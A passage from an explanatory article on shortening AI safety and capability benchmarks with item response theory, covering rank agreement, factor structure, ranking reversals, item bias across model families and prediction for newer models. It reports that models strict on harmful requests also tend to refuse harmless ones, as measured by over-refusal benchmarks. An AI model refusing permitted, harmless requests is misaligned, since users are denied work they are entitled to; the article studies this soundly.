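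The way the study measures agreement can't account for much of the shortfall. It compares the models' ability on the short test with their raw score on the full benchmark, which is a different quantity. But ρ was also 0.97 when Spagliardi and colleagues ranked models by ability on 3,000 random items, more than five times as many as random selection needed to pass 0.90. Adaptive testing also gives models different items, but that can't account for much either, because the plain greedy subset gives them all the same ones and also scored 0.82.

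The remaining explanation is the choice of items. Spreading the greedy subset over four levels of difficulty raised its ρ from 0.82 to 0.91, so part of the problem was that the chosen items were too similar in difficulty. Two models can score about the same on those items but very differently on easier or harder ones. The rest of the problem may come from differences between categories. Selecting by Fisher information favours items that follow the main pattern in the calibration data. If some categories follow a different pattern, their items get low discrimination values and are left out of the subset, although they still count in the full score. A breakdown of the chosen items by category would test this.

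The small number of models probably made the error worse. With ten of the 29 held out, each item's difficulty and discrimination were estimated from 19 responses. But WMDP had equally few models, and the adaptive method reached 0.90 there. Independent errors in the fitted discriminations would also tend to make the selection more random, and random selection did very well on SafetyBench. The error looks systematic because it persists even with 3,000 items.

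### Eight benchmarks, three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected their own responses, from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. They first fitted a separate ability for each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a smaller number of underlying traits that could explain how those abilities vary together. The analysis used the 134 models with a valid score on every item, and it favoured three factors:

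| Benchmark | Items | What earns a point | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 296 | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | 676 | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Answering truthfully | Truthfulness |
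| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | Refusing harmful requests | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | 520 | Refusing harmful requests | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | Handling sensitive health requests | Contextual harm |

Three factors explain 77% of the variation in the models' abilities, compared with 69% for two and 47% for one. Refusal strictness is almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01) and moderately related to contextual harm (0.65).

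The evidence for three factors is weaker than the evidence against a single factor. Some of the statistical criteria support two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion. The factor names are also interpretations. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, so its placement under contextual harm is odd. The third factor may partly reflect the scoring method, since AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching responses for fixed phrases.

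Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlates at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77. In an average of the three, a strict model's gains on the first two partly cancel its losses on the third, so models end up with similar averages. With 25 adaptive items, ρ for the average was 0.79. When the researchers reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing always earned a point, ρ rose to 0.96.

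For the average of all eight, the same reversal raised ρ from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 random items, a bigger improvement than any method of choosing items achieved. But the new average rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, so it measures strictness, and few people would want to choose a model on that basis. An evaluator who cares about both kinds of mistake could report two rankings, or accept that a single combined ranking needs more items.

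### When random items catch up

To test short versions of the benchmarks, the researchers calibrated on three quarters of the models and tried to recover the results of the rest, over 20 random splits. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, rankings from ten adaptively chosen items correlated with the full rankings at ρ = 0.92 to 0.94, using 97–99% fewer items. Estimates of the full scores from these items also had 18–34% less error than estimates from ten random items.

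The advantage of adaptive selection shrank quickly as items were added. It was 4–21% at 25 items, and by 50 items random selection estimated the score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. On the average of all eight (with OR-Bench-Hard reversed), random selection needed about 55 items to match the score error of 25 adaptive ones, and 75 to 100 to match their ρ of 0.92.

Fixed subsets did worse than adaptive tests. Three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each factor, gave ρ values of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Random sets of the same size gave 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so selecting the items made a large difference only for truthfulness. For the average of all eight benchmarks, a fixed subset did better than random selection at 10 to 50 items and worse above 50.

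Spagliardi and colleagues likewise found that random selection caught up with deliberate selection on AIR-Bench at about 50 items. They explain that the benchmark has few highly discriminating items, which deliberate selection soon uses up, while a random set includes more of them by chance as it grows. Yauney and colleagues found that Anchor Points, a clustering method, did best of their methods with ten items and worst with 1,000. When it divided MMLU-Pro into 1,000 groups, 47% of the groups held a single item and the largest tenth of the groups held half the benchmark, so a few selected items had to represent thousands of others.

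Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their savings agree with those of Spagliardi and colleagues, but the two studies' results on HarmBench look different. Ten adaptive items beat ten random ones in their study, while 17 adaptive items did not beat random ones in the earlier study. This is partly because their ten-item comparison measures error in the score and the earlier comparison measures rank. They also calibrated on more models and used 296 items instead of 400. Removing HarmBench's 100 requests for copyrighted text would leave roughly that many items, and a test without those requests would come closer to measuring a single ability.

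### When a safety benchmark measures reasoning

*BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, 2026) also covers capability tests. It fits a version of IRT that allows for several abilities to the responses of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten of which are meant to measure safety. Without using labels for what each benchmark measures, the method found two main abilities, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning.

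Most of the jailbreak and harmful-request benchmarks correlated strongly with the safety ability, at between −0.84 and −0.91. (The minus signs seem to reflect only the direction of the fitted scale, since Ai2 associates strong performance on these benchmarks with safety.) BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none (−0.06) with safety. WMDP had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning and no significant correlation with safety. Because WMDP counts dangerous knowledge as unsafe, models that reason badly tend to rank as the safest. An item-selection method that reproduces the WMDP ranking from 78 questions is therefore mostly reproducing a ranking of reasoning in reverse order.

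Ai2 also shortened the benchmarks. It kept the most informative 10% of the questions, preserving a mix of difficulties, and got nearly the same estimates of the models' underlying abilities as with the full set. This is weaker evidence than the other two studies, because Ai2 chose the questions from the same benchmarks it had used to fit the method, and judged the result by estimated abilities instead of full-benchmark scores. The method correctly predicted 79% of individual left-out responses, against 70% for guesses based on a model's average score. But the plain average was slightly better at ranking models on left-out questions.

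The number of abilities depends on which tests are included in the analysis. Ai2 included six reasoning benchmarks and found a reasoning ability, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a truthfulness test and found a truthfulness factor. Neither study found that one ability was enough to explain the scores, and Stewart and colleagues rejected a single ability even within HarmBench. This matters most for adaptive testing, which gives models different items and has to assume that those items measure the same thing.

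### What a ρ of 0.9 says about close models

Many of these results come from groups of very different models, which makes a high ρ easy to reach. In the eight-benchmark study, for example, the models range from one billion parameters to about a trillion.

A rough calculation shows how little it then says about close pairs. Suppose the full-benchmark scores follow a bell curve, and the short test adds the same amount of random error to every model's score. A ρ of 0.90 then means that about 14% of all pairs are in the wrong order. How those errors fall on close and distant pairs depends on how spread out the models are:

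| Gap on the full benchmark | Wrong order, scores with a standard deviation of 20 points | Wrong order, standard deviation of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 47% | 38% |
| 2 points | 44% | 27% |
| 5 points | 35% | 6% |
| 10 points | 22% | 0.1% |
| 20 points | 6% | almost never |

In the widely spread group, a test with a ρ of 0.90 puts two models that are two points apart in the wrong order 44% of the time, which is little better than chance. Raising ρ to 0.94 lowers that only to 42%. The error rates may be somewhat lower for closely related models that take the same items, because these models share many of their failures and much of the error in their scores cancels when they are compared.

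Yauney and colleagues also found, in real data, that a higher Kendall's τ did not mean a short test could separate closer models. With ten items chosen by Anchor Points, τ was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and 0.43 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On both, two models had to be about six points apart before the short test ordered them correctly 80% of the time. The models' scores ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA, which probably accounts for much of the difference in τ.

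Anthropic Red Team is a partial exception, because most models score within five points of each other on it and 51 adaptively chosen items still gave a ρ of 0.91. This is good evidence that choosing items can help rank close models, but it would be stronger if the study had reported how often pairs one or two points apart came out in the right order.

Telling two models apart is easier than ranking them. In the eight-benchmark study, a 40-item ability test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. Of the 41 pairs it could not distinguish, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same developer. Even these pairs gave different results on a median of 1,052 items across the eight benchmarks. Two models can therefore have nearly equal abilities and still fail on very different prompts, so the choice of items can decide which one looks safer.

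## When does the choice of items reverse the order of two models?

The choice of items can systematically reverse the order of two models only if each model is more likely than the other to pass some of the items. If one model is more likely to pass each item, it can rank behind the other on a subset only by chance.

### When one ability orders the models

The two-parameter model describes exactly this safe case. A model with a higher ability θ has a higher predicted chance of passing every item, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, point out. Take one model with θ = 1, another with θ = 0, and three items with equal discrimination (*a* = 1):

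| Item difficulty | Safer model passes | Less safe model passes | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 4 | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

The expected gap on any subset is the average of the leads on the kept items, and it is positive because every lead is positive, however hard the items are. Very hard items lower both scores and shrink the gap, which makes chance reversals more common, but adding enough items makes them rare. Weighting the items doesn't change the expected order either, as long as no weight is negative.

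These results don't require the logistic formula. They hold as long as the chance of passing each item rises with a single ability. *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series* describes such a model, called the monotone homogeneity model, in which the curves of different items may cross. One item can then be harder than another for an unsafe model and easier for a safe one, and the two models still keep their order. Conversely, *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* credits Grayson with proving in 1988 that, under similarly mild assumptions, a higher total score points to a higher ability.

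The argument fails if the chance of passing some items falls as the ability rises. A wrong answer key can cause this, and so can combining tests that reward opposite behaviour. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one ability to all the items of their eight safety benchmarks, HarmBench's items had an average loading of +0.92 on it and OR-Bench-Hard's had −0.64. The proportion of items from each of these two benchmarks can therefore determine where a strict model ranks.

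Both models must also be tested on the same items. Suppose one model passes 95% of direct requests and 80% of role-play requests, while a second passes 92% and 75%. If four fifths of the first model's items are role-play and four fifths of the second's are direct, the first scores 83% and the second 88.6%, although the first is better at both. This is Simpson's paradox, which *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) describes as a relationship that changes once a hidden third variable is taken into account. Using the same items for both models prevents this, but not the reversals in the rest of this section.

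### Models that do better on different items

Real models often break the single-ability rule. Luo and colleagues studied 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from the BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) reasoning tasks. One BBH task, Web of Lies, has 250 yes-or-no questions. BgGPT got all 122 questions right when the correct answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Hebrew-Gemma therefore scores higher on the full task, 51.2% to 48.8%, but BgGPT scores higher on any subset in which most of the correct answers are "Yes".

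Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Two versions of Mistral 7B scored 109 and 113 out of 250 on a task about humorous misspellings of names. One led by about 30 points on items whose correct answer was A, and the other led by about 35 points on items whose correct answer was C. A subset that kept the mix of tasks fixed could still reverse their order, because these differences are between items in the same task.

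Across the whole BBH benchmark, a version of Phi-3-mini got 3,253 items right and a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 3,239, so Phi led by 14. Of the 2,158 items that only one model got right, Phi got 1,086 and DeepSeek got 1,072. Removing 15 of Phi's 1,086 items, about 0.25% of the benchmark, would put DeepSeek ahead.

To model such patterns, Luo and colleagues place the models and the items on a shared two-dimensional map and predict each response from

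logit P = θ + β − distance,

where logit P is ln(P/(1 − P)), β is the item's easiness and the distance is between the model and the item on the map. Two models with the same θ can then have different chances on an item, because one is closer to it. On a sample of 100 models, adding the distances improved predictions of held-out responses even after the researchers had allowed for each model's results on each task and correct answer. Log-loss fell from 0.354 to 0.332.

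Part of the pattern comes from how the evaluator scores the answers. A separate experiment on four benchmarks kept the prompt the same and scored either the letter of each option or its text. Items with the same correct option clustered more closely on the map when the evaluator scored the letter. An item may therefore favour a model because of the answer format rather than what the question tests.

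Subtracting this effect changes the ranking but doesn't reliably correct it. Among the 1,348 models, removing the estimated effect of the correct answer from the scores moved Phi from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th, and the median model moved 61 places. In the four-benchmark experiment, a similar adjustment reduced the agreement between the letter-scored and text-scored rankings of 17 models from ρ = 0.98 to 0.88.

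### The condition for a reversal

Let *d*<sub>j</sub> be model A's chance of passing item *j* minus model B's. The full-benchmark gap is the average of *d* over all *N* items. Give each item a selection weight *w*<sub>j</sub>, scaled so that the weights average 1. If the evaluator keeps *n* items and counts them equally, each kept item has weight *N*/*n* and each dropped item has weight 0. Then

subset gap = (1/N) Σ w<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub> = full gap + Cov(w, d),

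where the covariance is

Cov(w, d) = (1/N) Σ (w<sub>j</sub> − 1)(d<sub>j</sub> − full gap).

The covariance is positive if the evaluator tends to keep items on which A does comparatively well, and negative if it tends to keep items on which B does. The order reverses when the covariance has the opposite sign to the full gap and a larger absolute value. For example, if A leads by two points on the full benchmark, any covariance below −2 points puts B ahead on the subset.

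Random selection makes the covariance zero on average. Every item, whichever model it favours, has the same chance, *n*/*N*, of being kept and a weight of *N*/*n* if it is kept, so its average weight is (*n*/*N*) × (*N*/*n*) = 1. Any single random subset will still favour one model slightly more than the full set does, and a chance reversal occurs when this difference is large enough.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, breaks the error of any sample average into three factors. For the gap between two models,

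Cov(w, d) = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ<sub>d</sub>.

Here *f* is the share of items kept, σ<sub>d</sub> is the standard deviation of *d*, and *r* is the correlation between *d* and whether the evaluator kept the item. The identity is exact however the evaluator chose the items. It also holds for recorded results, where *d* is +1, 0 or −1.

In the example from the section on random subsets, A scores 95% and B 93% on 1,000 items, and σ<sub>d</sub> is 0.244. A 100-item subset reverses their order if *r* is below −0.027. Under random selection, *r* has a typical size of 1/√(*N* − 1), or 0.032, so about 19% of these subsets reverse the order, as before. A 500-item subset reverses it only if *r* is below −0.082, which happens in 0.5% of random subsets.

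If the evaluator's selection rule has even a weak negative correlation (*r* = −0.1), B leads by 5.3 points on 100 items and still leads by 0.4 points on 500.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and reporting it. With a correlation that size, answers from 2.3 million people estimate Trump's share of the vote no better than a true random sample of about 400. The same correlation matters less for a benchmark, which is far smaller than an electorate. But picking items for a reason, such as how well they separated earlier models, can easily produce a much larger correlation.

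### Direct requests and role-play

Suppose a benchmark consists half of direct harmful requests and half of requests wrapped in role-play. Model A is safe on 98% of the direct requests but only 70% of the role-play. Model B is safe on 92% and 85%. B is the safer model on the full benchmark, by 88.5% to 84%. The table shows how their scores change with the mix of items:

| Share of direct requests | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
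|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (full benchmark) | 84.0% | 88.5% | B by 4.5 points |
| 60% | 86.8% | 89.2% | B by 2.4 points |
| 71.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Tie |
| 80% | 92.4% | 90.6% | A by 1.8 points |
| 90% | 95.2% | 91.3% | A by 3.9 points |

A leads by 6 points on direct requests and trails by 15 on role-play, so A ranks first overall only when direct requests make up more than 15/(6 + 15), or 71.4%, of the items. An evaluator could cross that threshold by accident, for instance by dropping the longer prompts to save money.

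The covariance gives the same answer. With 80% direct requests, the weights are 1.6 for a direct request and 0.4 for a role-play request, so the average of *w* × *d* is (1.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 15)/2 = 1.8 points. A's lead on the full set is −4.5 points, so the covariance is 1.8 − (−4.5) = 6.3 points. This is larger than the 4.5-point gap, so the order reverses.

Adding items helps only if the mix is right. The next table assumes that the benchmark is very large and that, within each type of request, the two models' failures are unrelated:

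| Items | Wrong order with 50% direct requests | Wrong order with 80% direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 68% |
| 400 | 3% | 83% |
| 1,600 | under 0.1% | 97% |

Adding items also makes the error bars more misleading. With 100 items in the 80/20 mix, a typical 95% interval for A's lead runs from −5.6 to 9.2 points, which includes the true figure of −4.5. With 400 items, it runs from −1.9 to 5.5 and excludes the true figure. By about 1,700 items, it also excludes zero, and A looks significantly safer. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the general pattern for election polls. If the sampled share of the population and the correlation stay the same, the distance between the estimate and the truth, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

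On a benchmark of ordinary size, the evaluator eventually runs out of direct requests. If the benchmark has 500 direct requests and 500 role-play items, a subset that is 80% direct requests can't have more than 625 items. Any items added after that are role-play, and the expected order becomes correct once the subset has more than 700 items. But few evaluators who want to save money would keep 70% of the benchmark.

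This reversal can also happen with every item in use, because ranking by estimated ability weights each item by its discrimination, as the previous section explained. If direct requests have a discrimination of 2 and role-play requests have 0.5, the scaled weights are again 1.6 and 0.4, and A ranks ahead of B.

A pair's risk of reversal therefore depends on the size of the gap relative to how much the lead varies between items, not on the gap alone. A and B are 4.5 points apart, yet a moderate change in the mix reverses them. Two models half a point apart would keep their order under any mix if the better one led by half a point on both types of request.

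### Items that favour a family of models

Reversals of this kind could affect whole groups of models. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may do well on the same items. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF), a concept from exam design, when it is easier for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. A difference in pass rates alone isn't DIF, because a family of models that is safer overall should have higher pass rates on most items.

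One way to represent DIF is to add a term δ to the two-parameter formula that depends on the model's family:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b) + δ).

Suppose A has θ = 0.3, B has θ = 0, and an item has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Without DIF, A passes with probability 0.57 and B with 0.50. If δ is −0.5 for A's family and +0.5 for B's, A passes with probability 0.45 and B with 0.62. B, the less safe model, is now more likely to pass this item, which could not happen if the models differed only in a single ability.

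The groups can also be languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that, on average, 48% of the items in MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, showed significant DIF relative to English, as did 32% of the tested MMLU items. For Swahili, the MMLU figure was 69%.

Differential item functioning (DIF) can change the order of models A and B only if the subset changes the balance between items that favour A's family and items that favour B's. If the subset keeps both kinds in the same proportions as the full benchmark, their effect on the gap between A and B stays the same.

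### The Zheng and Yang experiment

Zheng and Yang, whose random half-benchmarks appeared in the section on sample size, drew those random subsets as controls for a test of DIF. They used public results for thousands of open-weight models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five capability benchmarks. For each benchmark, they did the following:

1. They split the models into two halves by owner, meaning the account that uploaded the model, so that no owner's models were in both halves.
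2. In one half, they estimated a profile of abilities for each model, without using the family labels. The profiles had between 8 and 128 dimensions, depending on how many were needed to predict held-out responses.
3. They measured how much each item still favoured some families over others after accounting for the profiles.
4. Within each subject and difficulty level, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF. They weighted these so that every subject and level counted as much as in the full benchmark.
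5. They ranked the models in the other half on the kept items, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

The controls were 1,000 random subsets with the same number of items and the same mix of subjects and broad difficulty levels as the low-DIF subset, so these factors can't explain any extra reversals in that subset.

The table covers pairs of models from different families and owners that scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark:

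| Benchmark | Kendall's τ with the full ranking | Near ties reversed, low-DIF subset | Near ties reversed, typical random subset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 points |
| BBH | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 points |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 points |

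All of these subsets do well by the usual standard, with τ at least 0.90 and only 2.5–4.2% of all cross-family pairs changing order. But on MMLU-Pro, the low-DIF half reversed nearly half of the near ties, so its order for those pairs was hardly better than chance. On four of the five benchmarks, the low-DIF half reversed more near ties than any of the 1,000 random subsets.

Wider gaps between models made reversals less common but did not prevent them. Among all cross-family pairs up to five points apart on MMLU-Pro, the low-DIF subset reversed 23.6% and the typical random subset reversed 4.5%. Keeping 70% of MMLU-Pro's items instead of 50% helped, but the low-DIF subset still reversed 39.3% of near ties.

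WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, is an exception. Its items favoured particular families, and the pattern was similar in both halves of the models, but removing the items with the most DIF reversed no more near ties than removing items at random. Zheng and Yang conclude that a repeatable DIF pattern doesn't by itself imply an effect on the ranking. WinoGrande also has only 1,267 items, so its random halves already reversed more than a third of the near ties.

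### How much of this is due to families?

Family differences explain only part of the result. Near ties between models of the same family also reversed more often on the low-DIF subsets than on random ones, by about ten points on each of the four affected benchmarks. The increase was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger for pairs from different families. Differences between families can't have directly separated models of the same family, so choosing low-DIF items evidently changes the mix of items in other ways too.

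The size of the effect also depends on how the ability profiles are estimated. When Zheng and Yang used a standard multidimensional IRT model, the excess fell from 24.4 points to 9.2 on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BBH. The same four benchmarks still had significantly more reversals than their controls, and WinoGrande still didn't. The original result also held when they changed the pool of models, including when they left out each family in turn.

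Part of the apparent DIF may be a difference in abilities that the profiles missed. To check, Zheng and Yang looked for replacement items that required nearly the same abilities as the low-DIF ones. With a strict matching rule, they could replace less than 0.25% of the low-DIF items, by weight, on MMLU-Pro, BBH and MMLU, so the experiment can't separate the effect of family from the effect of ability. An evaluator who keeps those items still gets the reversals, because the covariance condition doesn't depend on why an item favours a model.

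They also found no type of content that would let an evaluator spot high-DIF items. Two language models, which were not told which items had high DIF, labelled 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls for features such as factual knowledge, wordplay and negation. No feature was reliably more common in either group. No model family gained consistently from the low-DIF subsets. For example, the same Gemma models gained 2.0 points on MMLU but lost 0.5 on HellaSwag.

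Zheng and Yang don't call the low-DIF ranking fairer or more accurate than the full one, and they don't recommend deleting high-DIF items. They note that they inferred each model's family from its name, that MMLU and MMLU-Pro share content, and that all the responses came from a single collection. Their experiment shows that a selection can match the benchmark's subjects and difficulty, agree closely with the full ranking, and still reverse a large share of near ties. It doesn't show how often the selection methods that evaluators use have this effect.

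### What a safety version would need

All five benchmarks test capabilities. No comparable study of a safety benchmark seems to exist, and one would be difficult with the available data. Zheng and Yang had between 1,823 and 5,000 models per benchmark, while the safety studies by Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had at most 82 and 192. Zheng and Yang also required at least 20 models per family. Of the developers in the larger safety study, only Alibaba, with 36 Qwen models, would meet that minimum. Mistral AI had 19 models, OpenAI 17 and Google 16.

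A bigger obstacle is that most models in the safety data come directly from their developers. Zheng and Yang could put different owners' versions of Llama in each half because many people upload modified copies. If nearly every family has a single owner, splitting by owner puts nearly every family entirely in one half. A safety study would need many modified versions of each open-weight model, or a different way to separate the models that choose the items from those being ranked. Modified versions may have lost some of their safety training, in which case the results might not apply to the originals.

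Running 1,823 models on the 5,067 items that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed would be expensive, because it would require collecting and grading more than nine million responses.

The study would also have to account for several safety abilities, which can conflict, before attributing any difference to model family. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, ability on the harmful-request benchmark AHB correlated at −0.56 with ability on TruthfulQA. If one family is strict about harmful requests and another is truthful, an analysis that assumes a single ability would find DIF on both benchmarks, even though the families only have different strengths.

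Grading adds a difficulty that multiple-choice tests mostly avoid. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 wordings of the grading model's instructions. The average τ between two wordings was 0.89, so on average slightly less than one of the 15 pairs changed order. The changes were mostly among the middle four models, while the safest and least safe kept their places. If a grader misreads one family's style of refusal, its mistakes will look like DIF. Researchers would have to repeat the analysis with different graders to find the items that favour a family under every grader.

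They would also need repeated runs, at least on some benchmarks. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the same models again, the median model's score changed on 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer, which uses a stable classifier as its grader. On TruthfulQA, which scores answers by their similarity to reference answers, it changed on 25%. With that much noise, one response per item would reveal only the largest differences between families.

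## Does a subset chosen on older models still rank newer ones?

Evaluators usually want to rank models that are newer, and often stronger, than the calibration models used to choose the items. The subset is useful only if its items also separate the newer models. If the method predicts full-benchmark scores from the subset, its formula must also hold for the newer models.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

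*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods of estimating a model's full score from a subset of items. It used 19 benchmarks, 18 for language and one for image recognition, each with full results for between 83 and 448 models. Every method could use the complete results of some models, but only 50 items from each model whose score it had to estimate.

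In the easier test, the fully scored models were a random three quarters of the pool, so the remaining quarter resembled them. The plain average of 50 random items was off by 4.8 points. A regression on the answers to 50 random items, fitted on the fully scored models, lowered the error to 2.9 points and reduced it by an average of 37% per benchmark. Choosing the items carefully added little. The best method searched 10,000 random subsets for the one that gave the best regression, and it reduced the error by 42% instead of 37%.

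In the harder test, the methods got full results only for the lower-scoring half of the models and had to estimate the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
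| Best of 10,000 random subsets plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points (weighted average) | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| IRT combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW (explained below) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The plain average did as well as before, since it uses nothing from the older models. The regression's error more than quadrupled, and using four times as many items barely reduced it. The items were chosen at random, so this systematic error comes from the regression formula.

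One cause is that regression pulls unusual scores towards the average of the scores it was fitted on. Suppose the older models average 50%, and half of the variation in their scores on the 50 items is chance. The best-fitting rule then counts only half of a model's distance from 50%, so it predicts 65% for a model that passes 80% of the sample. That suits an older model, which was probably lucky, but is wrong for a new model that really is that good. Chance matters less with 200 items, so this can't be the whole explanation. The weights that the regression gives to individual items probably don't carry over to stronger models either.

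This was a severe test, because none of the fully scored models was near the top. An evaluator with full results for last month's best models would have to extrapolate less. Bowyer and colleagues later beat the regression methods on leaderboard data from the same study. They chose items that predict the full score without duplicating one another, and their formula used pairs of items as well as single ones. But the formula still has to learn from models that someone has already scored in full.

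Zhang and colleagues also found that, for almost every method except the plain average, errors tended to be larger for models less similar to the fully scored ones. They measured similarity by how often two models pass and fail the same items, beyond what their scores would produce by chance. For example, two models that each score 90% and fail independently would agree on 82% of items. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

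Newer models don't always score higher on safety benchmarks. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open-source chat models on trust benchmarks. The average change was 8 points, and 47.5% of the 40 changes were declines. The older models may therefore already cover the range of the newer ones' safety scores, which would make the largest errors in the table less likely. But a new version can fail items that its predecessor passed. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

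### Correcting the sample average

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that beat the plain average for stronger models. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from other areas of statistics. It works as follows:

1. Run the new model on a random sample of items.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the new model's result on an item from the older models' results on that item.
3. Use it to predict the new model's result on every item in the benchmark.
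4. Subtract the average prediction on the sample from the average prediction on the whole benchmark, and add the difference to the model's actual average on the sample.

Suppose the new model passes 84% of its sample, and the predictions average 80% on the sample but 76% on the whole benchmark. The sample is apparently four points easier than the benchmark, so the estimate is 84% minus four points, or 80%. If every prediction were ten points too low, both averages would fall by ten points and the estimate would stay the same. Even with useless predictions, the estimate converges on the true score as the sample grows, because the sample is random.

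With stronger models, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but it reduced the error by only 12.6% on average, compared with 30.4% for similar models. The gain is limited because AIPW can remove at most a share

r² / (1 + n/N)

of the variance, where *r* is the correlation between the predicted and actual results on single items, *n* is the sample size and *N* is the size of the benchmark. With 50 items out of 1,000, an *r* of 0.73 lowers the standard error by about 30%, and an *r* of 0.5 lowers it by about 13%. Single passes and failures are hard to predict, especially for a model unlike the older ones.

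The advantage also shrinks as the sample grows, to 2.3% at 200 items. Doubling the sample from 50 to 100 random items can reduce error more than using AIPW. For the stronger models, the plain average was off by 3.1 points with 100 items, while AIPW was off by 4.0 with 50. On the image benchmark, which has 50,000 items, AIPW with 50 items beat the plain average with 100, except for the models least like the older ones.

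Like BestRand, AIPW may improve the order less than the scores, because it mainly corrects an error shared by models tested on the same items. If the evaluator used one set of predictions for two models, both would get the same correction and their order wouldn't change. AIPW fits a separate regression for each model, so it could improve the order somewhat, but Zhang and colleagues measured only errors in the scores.

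### Keeping tasks of medium difficulty

Ndzomga measured rank order as well as scores, using eight agent benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The study's mid-range difficulty filter keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time, and the evaluator ranks new agents by their plain average on those tasks. IRT motivates this range, but the evaluator doesn't have to fit an IRT model.

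The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks. It was unsuitable for the eighth, the scientific coding benchmark SciCode, because only four of its 65 tasks had pass rates in that range.

Ndzomga compared the filter with other ways of choosing tasks. In the table, "best" uses whichever method did best on each benchmark, and "average" covers all the methods:

| Agents to rank | Best ρ | Best τ | Average τ | Best R² for scores |
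|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent left out at a time | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Agents with an unseen scaffold | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Score predictions got much worse over time, but the order held up fairly well. The filter alone had an average ρ of 0.95 for later agents on the seven suitable benchmarks. Still, a τ of 0.80 on unseen scaffolds means that one pair in ten is in the wrong order, and getting that result requires picking the best method for each benchmark, which is hard to do without the full results. The average τ of 0.73 means that about one pair in seven is in the wrong order.

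The test on later agents was also easier than real use. It chose the tasks again before each new agent, using the full results of every earlier agent. An evaluator who runs new agents only on the kept tasks won't have full results for them, so the test doesn't show how long a fixed set would last. Ndzomga found that the quality of the selection declined over three and a half months of submissions to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A sudden jump in ability can make the kept tasks obsolete faster.

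Ndzomga therefore recommends occasional full runs, and selecting a new subset if ρ falls below 0.75. This threshold seems too low for ranking close models, because if scores follow a bell curve, about 22% of model pairs are in the wrong order when ρ is 0.75.

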